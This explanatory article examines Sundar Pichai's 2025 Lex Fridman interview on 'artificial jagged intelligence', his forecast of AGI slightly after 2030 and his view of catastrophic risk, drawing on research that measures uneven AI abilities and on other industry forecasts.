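# Sundar Pichai on "artificial jagged intelligence", the date of AGI and the risk of catastrophe

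## The June 2025 interview and the terms it used

Sundar Pichai is the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. In an interview released on 5 June 2025, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had reached a stage he called "artificial jagged intelligence", in which it improves rapidly but still makes trivial errors. He expected AI to reach about human level slightly after 2030. He called the underlying risk of catastrophe "pretty high" but trusted humanity to rise to meet it.

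The interview was episode 471 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*#471*, 2025). It lasted nearly two hours and also covered Pichai's childhood, Google Search, web browsers and football. His remarks on artificial jagged intelligence, the date of AGI and the risk of catastrophe all fall within about eight minutes of the recording (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*).

### Pichai and Google in mid-2025

Pichai grew up in Chennai, studied materials science at Stanford and business at Wharton, and joined Google in 2004. He became known there for his work on products, especially the Chrome browser. He became head of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019, and still held both posts in September 2026, when Lake profiled him in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says this one uncomfortable habit gets young workers*. He is not an AI researcher, and when he told Fridman that the technology had much further to go, he relied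 partly on the opinion of the researchers who work for him.

Pichai oversees most of what the interview touched on. Google runs Search, YouTube, Android, a large cloud computing business and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. Pichai created the laboratory in 2023 by merging two rival research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and chose DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis to lead it. Hassabis became its chair in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it and reports to Pichai, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), a message to staff. Pichai also oversees Waymo, a driverless taxi company that is separate from Google within Alphabet.

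A year before the interview, many commentators wanted Pichai to step down. Fridman remembered dozens of articles arguing that he should because Google was losing the AI race. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew historical figures with the wrong race, and Pichai told employees that this was "totally unacceptable" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). Ben Thompson, the analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, concluded that Google's real problem was its culture and that change had to come "from the top down". In December 2024, Pichai was still pressing staff to work faster (Ma, 2024, *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'*).

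Opinion of Google's AI had improved by the time Pichai sat down with Fridman. Gemini 2.5 Pro was leading on many benchmarks, and Google was processing 480 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Alphabet was worth about $2 trillion and took in nearly $100 billion a quarter, according to figures the investor David Friedberg gave when he spoke to Pichai on another podcast that May, in a transcript from The Singju Post. But two American courts had ruled against Google as a monopolist, one over search and one over part of its advertising business, and chatbots were competing for the questions that people used to type into its search box. Opinion of Google's AI has since soured again in some quarters. In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, wrote in his newsletter Marcus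 on AI of Gemini models "falling behind".

Pichai and Fridman recorded the interview in the last week of May 2025. Google had held I/O, its annual developer conference, on 20 and 21 May, and in a product demonstration filmed shortly before the interview, an employee asks Fridman whether he caught the event "last week". Pichai had just presented new AI products to developers and the press, and in the interview he cites several of them, such as the video generator Veo 3, as examples of progress.

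### The questions and their definitions

Fridman led into the subject by asking whether scaling laws still held or whether progress would stall. Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have observed in how AI models improve with more computing power and data. The episode outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists scaling laws, followed immediately by AGI and ASI, and then p(doom).

Pichai saw "significant headroom" and expected gains from pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from the further training that follows it, and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. He named computing power as the constraint. In each generation, he explained, Google could offer a very large Ultra model, but it would be slow and expensive to run. The company instead released the smaller Pro model, which he put at 80 or 90 percent of Ultra's capability, and then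 tried to make the next Pro as good as the previous Ultra. The models most people used were therefore perhaps a few months behind the best that Google could deliver. Pichai said he asks himself each year whether ten times more computing power will bring progress, and he felt able to predict a lot of progress only for the year ahead. Fridman then asked him to look five years ahead.

That question was about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI at about human level across a wide range of mental work. Fridman set the bar somewhat differently, at "basically human expert level at a lot of the main fields" that people pursue, and he called this a loose definition. Expert level is a much higher standard than ordinary adult ability, which makes the forecast date later, but requiring it in only "a lot of" the fields rather than all of them makes the date earlier. Fridman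 named no fields and no test, so two people could agree on what a machine can do in 2031 and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Fridman described artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as what AGI turns into, "presumably quickly", by improving itself until it is far superior to humans across all those disciplines. His definition includes a prediction that AGI will rapidly make itself superhuman. Someone could expect human-level AI and still doubt this, since further gains might depend on slow experiments or scarce computer chips. ASI usually means only AI that is far better than humans across all fields, however long it takes to develop.

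Pichai did not correct either definition or offer one of his own. Before answering, he said that people keep moving the line for AGI and that the term hardly mattered to him. His date therefore refers to AGI as Fridman defined it, if it refers to any exact definition.

The last of the three questions was about p(doom), a half-joking term from the AI community. The "p" stands for probability, and the figure people give is a personal estimate because there are no past cases to calculate it from. Fridman described it as the probability that AGI and then ASI might destroy all of human civilization, and he put his own estimate at about 10 percent. He did not set a time limit or specify whether the estimate should already allow for everything people would do to prevent the disaster, and Pichai's answer depends on the second point. Pichai gave no number. Fridman praised the answer and, instead of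 asking for a number, brought up the chance that humanity would destroy itself without AI.

### Pichai's earlier statements on AI

Little of this was new for Pichai. In January 2018 he told an audience in San Francisco that AI was "more profound" than electricity or fire. Kantrowitz (2024), who was there, recalled in *Inside the Crisis at Google* that the claim stunned the audience. Pichai repeated it on American television in 2023 and again to Fridman, saying he had to back himself. The claim is usually quoted without what he said next in 2018. According to Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*, he added that fire "kills people, too", and that humanity had to overcome its downsides before it could enjoy the benefits. In 2025 he was optimistic in much the same way, treating the danger as real but expecting human effort to overcome it.

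He had also long used the failures of Google's own products to lower expectations of AI. In 2022, after a public controversy over whether a chatbot might have feelings, he was asked about sentient AI. He replied that the technology was far from sentient and might never get there, and he pointed to how "broken" Google Assistant still was in certain cases (Robison, 2022). In 2023 he said Google was adding AI to its products cautiously because the technology was powerful and prone to mistakes (Fortune, 2023). That year he also called for regulation, including laws against harmful deepfakes.

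Pichai had been much more optimistic in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and companies. In his speech there, *The AI Action Summit* (2025), he predicted a "golden age of innovation" and warned that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The problems he listed were factual errors, deepfakes, the effect on jobs, the demand for energy and unequal access. He did not list catastrophe, and the prepared text contains no reference to AGI. He asked governments to rely on existing laws where they could, fill gaps without writing whole new codes, and keep their rules consistent across borders. Less than four months later, he told Fridman that the underlying risk was pretty high. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, since one can fear both a technology and going without it. But an official who had heard only the Paris speech would have had no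 reason to suspect that he thought the risk was high.

Asked in the interview whether AI might be the greatest productivity multiplier in history, Pichai argued that it differs from electricity or the internet because it is "recursively self-improving", or at least capable of that. This claim bears on both the AGI forecast and the risk of catastrophe. In the strict sense, the term means that an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does better research, and so on. Fridman later included the same mechanism in his definition of ASI.

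Pichai's example falls short of it. He described watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, start from nothing and grow strong in the course of a day. Such a program improves by playing against itself, but engineers designed its learning method and the program does not alter it. Later in the conversation, Pichai gave a better measure of how far the loop had progressed when he estimated that AI had raised the speed of Google's engineers by 10 percent. He rightly considered that a very large gain for a company with tens of thousands of engineers, but people were still doing the engineering. He hoped that humans would always stay "in the loop".

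### How much weight the answers can bear

These were spoken answers to questions that Fridman framed as small talk. Pichai had mentioned that scaling was a favourite topic in Google's micro kitchens, the snack areas in its offices, and Fridman introduced AGI and p(doom) as further "kitchen" questions. Fridman was also a friendly interviewer, who had gone for a walk with Pichai the year before and spent part of the conversation thanking him for Google's products. A person typed the transcript, which carries a warning about possible errors and gives the remark on risk in two different wordings.

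Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) warns that statements about the future, including those about the company's development of AI, rest on assumptions that may fail, and that readers should not rely on them unduly. Nobody drafted or checked Pichai's podcast answers in that way, and they commit Alphabet to nothing. They also depended on how the interviewer put the question. On the evening of 4 June, about a week after the recording and a day before its release, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Pichai whether AI might never reach AGI. "Oh, it's entirely possible," he replied, in the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). That is consistent with thinking AGI will most likely arrive soon after 2030, but anyone who heard only the date would have thought him surer than he was.

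Pichai also had a financial reason to speak well of AI's prospects. Alphabet planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, up from about $20 billion a few years before, and that spending pays off only if AI keeps improving and people keep buying it. Pichai's own income depended on investors believing that this would happen. At the time of the interview he held a stock award whose size depended on Alphabet's shareholder return from 2023 to 2025, measured against other large American companies. It paid out at the maximum, twice the target, which came to about 1.35 million shares, worth about $400 million at the average price of March 2026. Munis (2026) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai's new $692 million compensation package* that the package that replaced it could bring him up to $692 million over three years, about half of it linked to the value of Waymo and the drone delivery company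 Wing. That later package cannot have influenced what he told Fridman.

Losing public trust can also cost Google money. According to Prakash, the company lost $100 billion in market value when its first chatbot, Bard, made a single factual mistake in a public demonstration in 2023. That gives Pichai good reason to sound reassuring about both errors and dangers.

Pichai's interests as Google's chief executive affect how much weight his remarks deserve, but they don't make the remarks false, and he had access to unreleased models and the people building them. His admissions that current systems fail at simple things and that the underlying risk is high go against Google's interest in being trusted, so they deserve somewhat more credit than the optimism around them. They don't deserve much more, because a company can also profit from the impression that its product is powerful enough to be dangerous.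 His AGI forecast is harder to discount in either direction, because an early date excites investors and alarms regulators, and he had to keep both content.

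## What "jagged" means and whether it describes AI

When Fridman asked whether AGI might arrive by 2030, Pichai first proposed another term, AJI, or artificial jagged intelligence. "I don't know who used it first, maybe Karpathy did," he said, referring to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla. Pichai thought the term fit because models were improving dramatically, yet anyone could "trivially find" them making numerical errors or miscounting the r's in "strawberry", which he believed most models got wrong. He said AI was in "the AJI phase", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript.

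He also described two "glimpses" of AGI. One was riding in a Waymo, "sometimes impatient", as it drove through a crowded San Francisco street. The other was Astra, a Google assistant that answers spoken questions about what a camera sees. The podcast then cuts to a demonstration in which a user asks what a skinny building is doing in the neighbourhood, and Astra replies that it is a street light. At the same time, other things he saw showed him that AGI was still far off.

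In these examples, the two glimpses come from a driving system and a camera assistant, while the errors come from chatbots. Any company has some products that work better than others. "Jagged" is more interesting when it describes a single system that does something very hard and then fails at something easy, which is how the people Pichai borrowed the term from used it.

### From consultants to Karpathy

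The word "jagged" entered the AI debate through an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested how well consultants worked with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They first circulated the paper in September 2023, and the journal Organization Science published it in March 2026. The 758 subjects worked for Boston Consulting Group and made up about 7 percent of its consultants at their level. Each first did a similar task to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

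In one part of the experiment, consultants worked on 18 tasks involved in inventing a product and bringing it to market. Those with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks and worked 25.1 percent faster, and their work was more than 40 percent higher in quality. Consultants who had scored below average at the start improved by 43 percent, and those above average by 17 percent.

The other part was a business case the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. Solving it meant checking a spreadsheet against interviews. Without AI, 84.5 percent of consultants found the correct answer. In the two groups with AI, 60.0 and 70.6 percent did, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the paper. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between what AI could and could not do "jagged" because tasks on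 either side seemed about equally difficult.

The drop of about 19 percentage points reflects how people used GPT-4 as well as its errors. Most consultants could solve the case unaided, so some of those with AI presumably accepted a wrong answer they would not have reached alone. The researchers chose the case to make GPT-4 fail, so the result shows that such tasks exist and can do harm, but not how common they are.

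Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024, calling it "the word I came up with" for the fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but still struggled with "some very dumb problems". His example was a model that could not tell which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultant study, replied three minutes later with a link to it. "I'm really doubting myself now," Karpathy answered, adding that he might have come across the phrase before. O'Toole (2026) recounted the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concluded that the study had probably inspired Karpathy. Pichai was therefore right to be unsure about the credit. He may have coined the initials AJI himself, since no earlier use is known.

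The meaning of "jagged" has shifted. The 2023 frontier separated tasks that a worker could safely hand to AI from those they could not. Karpathy used the word to describe AI itself. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes him contrasting AI with humans, whose abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Pichai then used the term for a phase of AI, which implies that the jaggedness will end.

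### Why ability is uneven

The strawberry error comes from the way language models receive text. Before a model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, often whole words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that does not include its letters. The model can count the r's only if its training has linked the token to its spelling, or if it first writes the word out letter by letter. The 9.11 error probably comes from the training text instead. Eleven is bigger than nine, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered chapters.

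Training data is uneven too. Metz points out that the internet records what people do online but has comparatively little about the physical world. People also rarely write down what everybody knows. Companies add to the unevenness by choosing what to include. Chess ability improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy believes this was because someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data, though many people took it for a sign of general progress. He said this in April 2026 in an interview at a conference held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which published it as *Andrej Karpathy* (2026).

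Karpathy's main explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Verifiability* (November 2025), he explained that a model can practise this way only if it can start again, make a great many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Answers can be marked right or wrong, and code can be run against tests. He expected AI to progress rapidly on such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts, and to lag on creative and strategic work and on anything that depends on context and common sense.

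In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) wrote that this kind of training had absorbed computing power originally meant for pre-training and accounted for most of the year's progress, so that models "spike" in ability near whatever can be checked. By April 2026 he thought that whether a task can be checked explained only part of the pattern, because many checkable tasks never get into training when nobody would pay for the result. He now attributed the pattern to "verifiable" plus "labs care".

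*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) formalizes this argument by modelling training as a limited budget of adjustments distributed among different abilities. It proves that if the adjustments stay concentrated on a few abilities, the gains must be uneven by at least a certain amount. It also proves that favouring one ability reduces the gains in others unless they share enough structure to benefit as well. If practice at mathematics also improves reasoning about car repairs, for example, the unevenness shrinks as training goes on. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, doubted that current models share much in this way, saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this "a very fundamental thing".

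### Measuring unevenness

An average score does not show this kind of unevenness. Suppose one system scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 on three skills and another scores 0.70 on each. Both average 0.70. If the scores are independent chances of success and a job needs all three skills, the first system completes it 18 percent of the time and the second 34 percent. But if the user knows about the first system's weak skill and can do that part of the job themselves, the first system gets the other two parts right 90 percent of the time and the second 49 percent. Which system is better depends on the job and on how much the user knows.

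Researchers at Pichai's own company have proposed a way to put a number on the unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people, task by task. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A result of +1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. They cap results at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extraordinary skill does not swamp the rest. Their jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks:

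*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

Here *zᵢ* is the capped result on task *i*, *z̄* is the average result and *N* is the number of tasks. A model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount on every task, has an index of zero. Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two Gemini models, the first of which was Google's leading model when Pichai spoke to Fridman.

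| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, or +1.99 | 14.25, or +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, or −1.02 | 75%, or +0.47 |
| Average result | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

On these figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was jagged in mid-2025. It was in roughly the top 3 percent of contestants in a demanding mathematics contest and the bottom 16 percent of people at visual puzzles. Its successor was better at both and less uneven, as one would expect if jaggedness is temporary. But two tests are very few, and Morris and colleagues meant them only as an example. The tests also have ceilings. A model that answered everything correctly would score +2.50 on the 15-question contest and +1.57 on the puzzles, for an index of 0.47. Some of the fall from 1.50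 to 0.91 may therefore come from the limit on how high a strong model can score. The cap has a similar effect, because a model far better than people at everything would count as perfectly smooth, however much its skills differed.

Other measurements also show that models have improved, but not that their abilities have become even. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro, on 428 questions in nine subtests, and compared them with six OpenAI models. The odds of a correct Gemini answer rose almost exponentially over the generations, but the gains were uneven, and OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern in visual reasoning. *GENSTRAT* (2026) looked for unevenness that a user could not have predicted. It used five features of a strategy game to estimate how strong a model should be at it, then measured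 how far the results differed from the estimate, after allowing for chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored close to zero on this measure because its strength hardly varied between games, but a model that plays consistently badly could score the same.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examines how unevenness affects users. He compares an AI to a bridge held up by pylons, which stand for the questions it can answer correctly. Between pylons the AI has to guess, and the guesses get worse as the gap widens. If gaps of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average gap is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance over the long gaps and so experiences an average of 6.8 metres. Someone who could tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly trust the bridge if they relied on the 5-metre figure.

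Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres, but the person still spends 80 percent of the walk over the longer ones. In the full model, where the pylons stand at random, the gap that a random question falls into is on average twice as long as the average gap, however many pylons there are. More training therefore improves an AI but leaves its gaps just as uneven relative to their average length. This is a reason to expect jaggedness to last, though it may stop mattering. Doubling the pylons cuts the average gap the person experiences to 3.4 metres, well within what the cautious user could tolerate. In practice, companies also put pylons where customers complain or where there is money to be made, as Karpathy observed, rather than at random, so the gaps people know about may close much faster than the rest.

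### Whether it is a phase

A few minutes earlier in the interview, Pichai had given part of his reason for calling it a phase. A year before, he said, Google's models would "do stupid things more often", and attempts to correct this caused more mistakes. Once the models passed a certain level of sophistication, he said, they could reason through delicate questions by themselves. He liked to remember that AI at any given moment is "the worst it'll ever be".

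His own examples have become dated, as he expected. By April 2026 Karpathy thought that companies had fixed the strawberry error, and Metz reported the same month that many weaknesses from 2024 and early 2025 had gone. However, a company can fix a famous question by training on it, and this is little evidence that its models will do better on less famous ones. By then Karpathy preferred a new example, the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. The best models recommended walking. Karpathy called it "insane" that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, could give this answer when it could also reorganise 100,000 lines of code and find unknown security holes. Stronger models have appeared since, and the question is now so well known that companies may fix it too.

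Less famous mistakes are harder to train away. Karpathy had an AI agent build an app in which users signed in with a Google account and bought credits through the payment company Stripe. The agent matched payments to users by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would have lost their credits. This mistake was in programming, where AI is strongest, and the code may well have run without errors. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of hundreds of small games without instructions. Untrained people could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems at the time could master none.

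AI has since improved further in areas where it was already strong. About a month after the interview was released, AI from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By June 2026 AI had also helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, according to *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay otherwise sceptical of such systems.

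These results show how much AI has improved, and in mathematics the improvement extends from school contests to research. Karpathy's argument implies that AI should do best in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. AI could excel there and still do very badly at other tasks, so success in mathematics cannot show that the jagged phase is ending.

Waymo, the first of Pichai's glimpses, has also developed unevenly. Its own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million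 rides a week on city streets. It has also recalled its software several times.

A human driver who saw police cars blocking the road would almost certainly stop, but might also be drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo's cars have neither problem. They fail less often than people but sometimes in ways that people would not, which is jaggedness in Karpathy's sense. Pichai told Fridman that with Waymo the first 80 percent had been easy and the final 20 percent took 80 percent of the time. If other kinds of AI follow the same pattern, the phase Pichai calls "artificial jagged intelligence" could be long.

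Morris and colleagues write that AI's abilities are, "and will likely remain, jagged", although they allow that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests using one model's strengths to cover another's weaknesses in scientific work. A team of models might then have fairly even abilities, even if each model's own abilities were jagged. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

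Humans are jagged too. Karpathy's review of 2025 includes a drawing of human and artificial intelligence as two spiky shapes that point in different directions. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, which a pocket calculator does at once. Morris and colleagues accept this point, and their measure treats the typical human pattern of strengths and weaknesses as smooth. By that standard, an AI with no weaknesses would still be jagged if its strengths were distributed differently from ours, so long as the cap did not hide the difference. With AI, people lose the ability to guess one skill from another. Someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always compare two decimals, and everyone relies on inferences like this when deciding whom to trust with what.

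The evidence therefore supports Pichai's description of AI as jagged better than it supports his word "phase". Particular failures do disappear, sometimes within months, but people look for new ones, and they will find and publicize one as long as any exist. A better sign that the phase had ended would be that new, ordinary tasks stopped producing surprises. Neither Karpathy's app nor Waymo's freeway closures suggest that this has happened.

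### Reactions to the term

The term has caught on among economists and engineers, including people who disagree about where AI is going. Metz presented it as an alternative to arguing over whether AI is as smart as a person, since AI can be far better at some tasks and far worse at others. The term also helps with predictions about work. Most jobs combine several tasks, and if AI can do only some of them, a worker may have more time for the others. Morris and colleagues suspect that systems with more even abilities would have little effect on jobs until they became cheap enough, and might then replace people wholesale.

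"Jagged" could also be a euphemism for "unreliable", especially when used by a company that sells the product. In *2025 in Review*, Breunig (2025) calls jagged intelligence a "fault line", names reliability and trust as the barriers to wide adoption, and thinks the immediate danger of AI comes from people who overestimate it. Pichai brought up the errors himself, but calling them a phase invites listeners to overlook them.

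Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts the word "jagged" but objects to "intelligence". In her essay for The Yale Review, she argues that the odd failures have persisted as models have improved. One of her examples is a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Mitchell suspects that high scores often reflect test questions that were already in the training data. She calls the name "artificial intelligence" the field's original sin because it leads people to imagine a mind, and she takes seriously the view that a language model is more like a library or a printing press.

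On that view, jaggedness is to be expected, since libraries cover some subjects better than others. The comparison is harder to apply to research mathematics, because a model cannot have memorised the solution to a previously unsolved problem the way it may have memorised the answer to a school problem about kiwis.

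## The forecast of AGI slightly after 2030

Fridman asked when AGI would arrive and suggested 2030 as a possibility. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Pichai replied, "I would say we will just fall short of that timeline," and a minute later said, "my sense is it's slightly after that". If Fridman had asked about 2035, Pichai might have picked a date slightly before it.

In the same answer, Pichai also predicted that progress by 2030 would be dramatic, whatever people called the result, and that society would be dealing with its good and bad consequences "in a big way". He felt this "strongly", whereas the date was only his "sense". Right after giving the date, he stressed again that the definition did not matter.

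Pichai could be firmer about dramatic progress because that prediction is hard to prove wrong. He named no measure of progress, and his one example of a consequence was AI-generated video, which people were already struggling to tell from real footage. The prediction would have failed if AI had hit the "wall" that Fridman had asked about a few minutes earlier. It has not, and most people would now accept that Pichai was right with more than three years to spare. He deserves more credit than anyone who expected a wall, but being right about progress is no evidence that he can predict when AGI will arrive.

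### Twenty years from 2010

Pichai supported the date by citing earlier forecasts. He said that people at DeepMind had talked in 2010 of reaching AGI in 20 years. In 2012 Jeff Dean of Google Brain showed an image from a neural network that could recognize a cat, and people at Google "all talked about couple decades". Counting 20 years from those dates gives 2030 and 2032, so "slightly after 2030" is roughly consistent with leaving those estimates unchanged.

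An estimate that has held up for 15 years deserves some respect, because predictions of human-level AI have often slipped. But Pichai did not explain how anyone arrived at 20 years, which is a suspiciously round number. DeepMind was also looking for money in 2010. Hassabis later recalled in a conversation at Stanford that investors were "quite confused" by his plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). The cat recognizer is weaker evidence. It was an early sign that large neural networks could learn from data, but it didn't show how far recognizing a cat was from doing expert work.

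### Room to improve

Pichai's technical argument was that AI could still improve in several ways. One is pre-training, in which a model adjusts itself to predict each next token of its training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error in these predictions falls smoothly as computing power grows:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Here *L* is the error and *C* is the computing power used in training. Using ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent. A company can use a curve like this to estimate the error of a model it has not yet built. But nobody knows how low the error must go before a model can do the work of an expert lawyer, so the curve can't be used to predict the date of AGI, even if it holds indefinitely.

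Post-training shapes the pretrained model with examples of good answers, people's ratings, and practice on tasks that a computer can mark. It includes the reinforcement learning that Karpathy blames for jaggedness. Because this reinforcement learning helps most with tasks that a computer can mark, it supports an early date for AGI better under a loose definition like Fridman's than under a strict one.

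Test-time compute is the computation a model does after someone asks it a question. The same model does better on hard problems when it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries several solutions and keeps the best, but each answer then takes longer and costs more. AI could therefore reach expert level while still too expensive for most uses, and people might disagree for some time about whether that was AGI.

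These are good reasons to expect progress, but not to expect AGI in 2031 rather than in 2028 or 2040. Pichai had just told Fridman that he could foresee a lot of progress for the year ahead, and 2030 was five times as far away.

### Computing power as the limit

Pichai described using ten times more computing power for AI over the next year. Five such years would multiply it by 100,000. Alphabet's spending has grown much more slowly. According to PPC Land, a trade site for marketers, it planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025 and between $175 billion and $185 billion for 2026. That is about 2.4 times as much. At that rate of growth, it would spend around $6 trillion in 2030, which no company could afford. Better chips and more efficient methods can make up part of the difference, but if progress depends mainly on computing power, it will probably slow around the end of the decade.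 AGI would then probably come either before the slowdown or well after it, whereas Pichai's date of slightly after 2030 falls between the two.

He may have meant a different limit, one on supplying AI to users. His example in 2025 was that Google could build a very large model but could not serve it cheaply, and in April 2026 he said of demand for Google's products, "We are supply-constrained." Such a shortage delays the use of AI more than its invention. The next month, in the Hard Fork podcast episode *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), the hosts asked him why Google sold access to its AI chips to rivals such as Anthropic. Pichai replied that without those customers Google would not have planned for the chips at all.

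In April 2026, Hassabis thought there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

### Other forecasts from 2025

Pichai's date was close to what others at Google were saying. At I/O, about a week before he recorded the interview, an interviewer asked Hassabis and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. Pichai told Fridman that he talked about scaling with both of them, among others, in the micro kitchens. His forecast is so close to Hassabis's that it should hardly count as a separate opinion, and perhaps for that reason it seems to have drawn little argument of its own.

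Hassabis had a much higher standard in mind than Fridman did. He defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". In a transcript from Versolexis, he told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that he chose the human mind because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. His dates have varied. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* gives his forecast as five to ten years. Within a week of the release of Pichai's interview, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, mocked Hassabis for saying that AGI would help people to colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030".

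At Davos in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task by early 2028 at the latest. That sounds like a harder standard than Fridman's and an earlier date than Pichai's, so Amodei and Pichai disagreed about how fast AI would improve as well as about what "AGI" means.

Karpathy, the most cautious of the group, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He used a definition he remembered from his time at OpenAI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, though he noted that people now usually leave out physical work. He thought AI agents still couldn't, among other things, operate a computer reliably or keep learning after training. He considered these problems solvable but hard, and he based his ten-year estimate on intuition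 from about 15 years in the field.

Karpathy and Pichai agreed that AI was jagged, and both compared it to driverless cars. Pichai saw a glimpse of AGI while riding in a Waymo. Karpathy, who had spent five years on Tesla's driving software, remembered how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a product. He argued that going from 90 to 99 percent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. If that holds for most jobs, AGI will arrive later than Pichai's "slightly after" 2030. Slow progress in reliability matters less if people can easily check AI's work, since an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time is useful in an office, even though the same error rate would be deadly in driving.

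### Pichai's answers in 2026

In two interviews about a week apart in late May 2026, Pichai gave different answers about when AGI would arrive. On Hard Fork he said he was unsure whether it would come in three to five years or in five to ten, but the progress of the past year or two made him feel that it was "on the closer side". Three to five years from then is 2029 to 2031, so his forecast was roughly the same as before or slightly earlier.

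He also explained why he plays down the term "AGI", as he had on the same podcast in 2023. Even if AGI takes ten years, he said, the technology will be so much more powerful in three that nobody should wait for AGI before preparing. This is a sensible reason to predict dramatic progress and to care more about that prediction than about the date.

On The Verge's podcast Decoder, Pichai refused to name a year and said that he had "always" answered that way. But he had given Hard Fork his two ranges only days before, and he told Fridman "slightly after" 2030. He had, however, always said that the label did not matter.

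PPC Land (2026) reported that Pichai put AGI three to five years away on Decoder, as a rough figure from conversations in the industry. But the phrase "three years, or five years" came from a question by the interviewer, Nilay Patel, and Pichai did not choose between them. Hard Fork is a better source for a range from Pichai, who gave two there, the second longer than the first.

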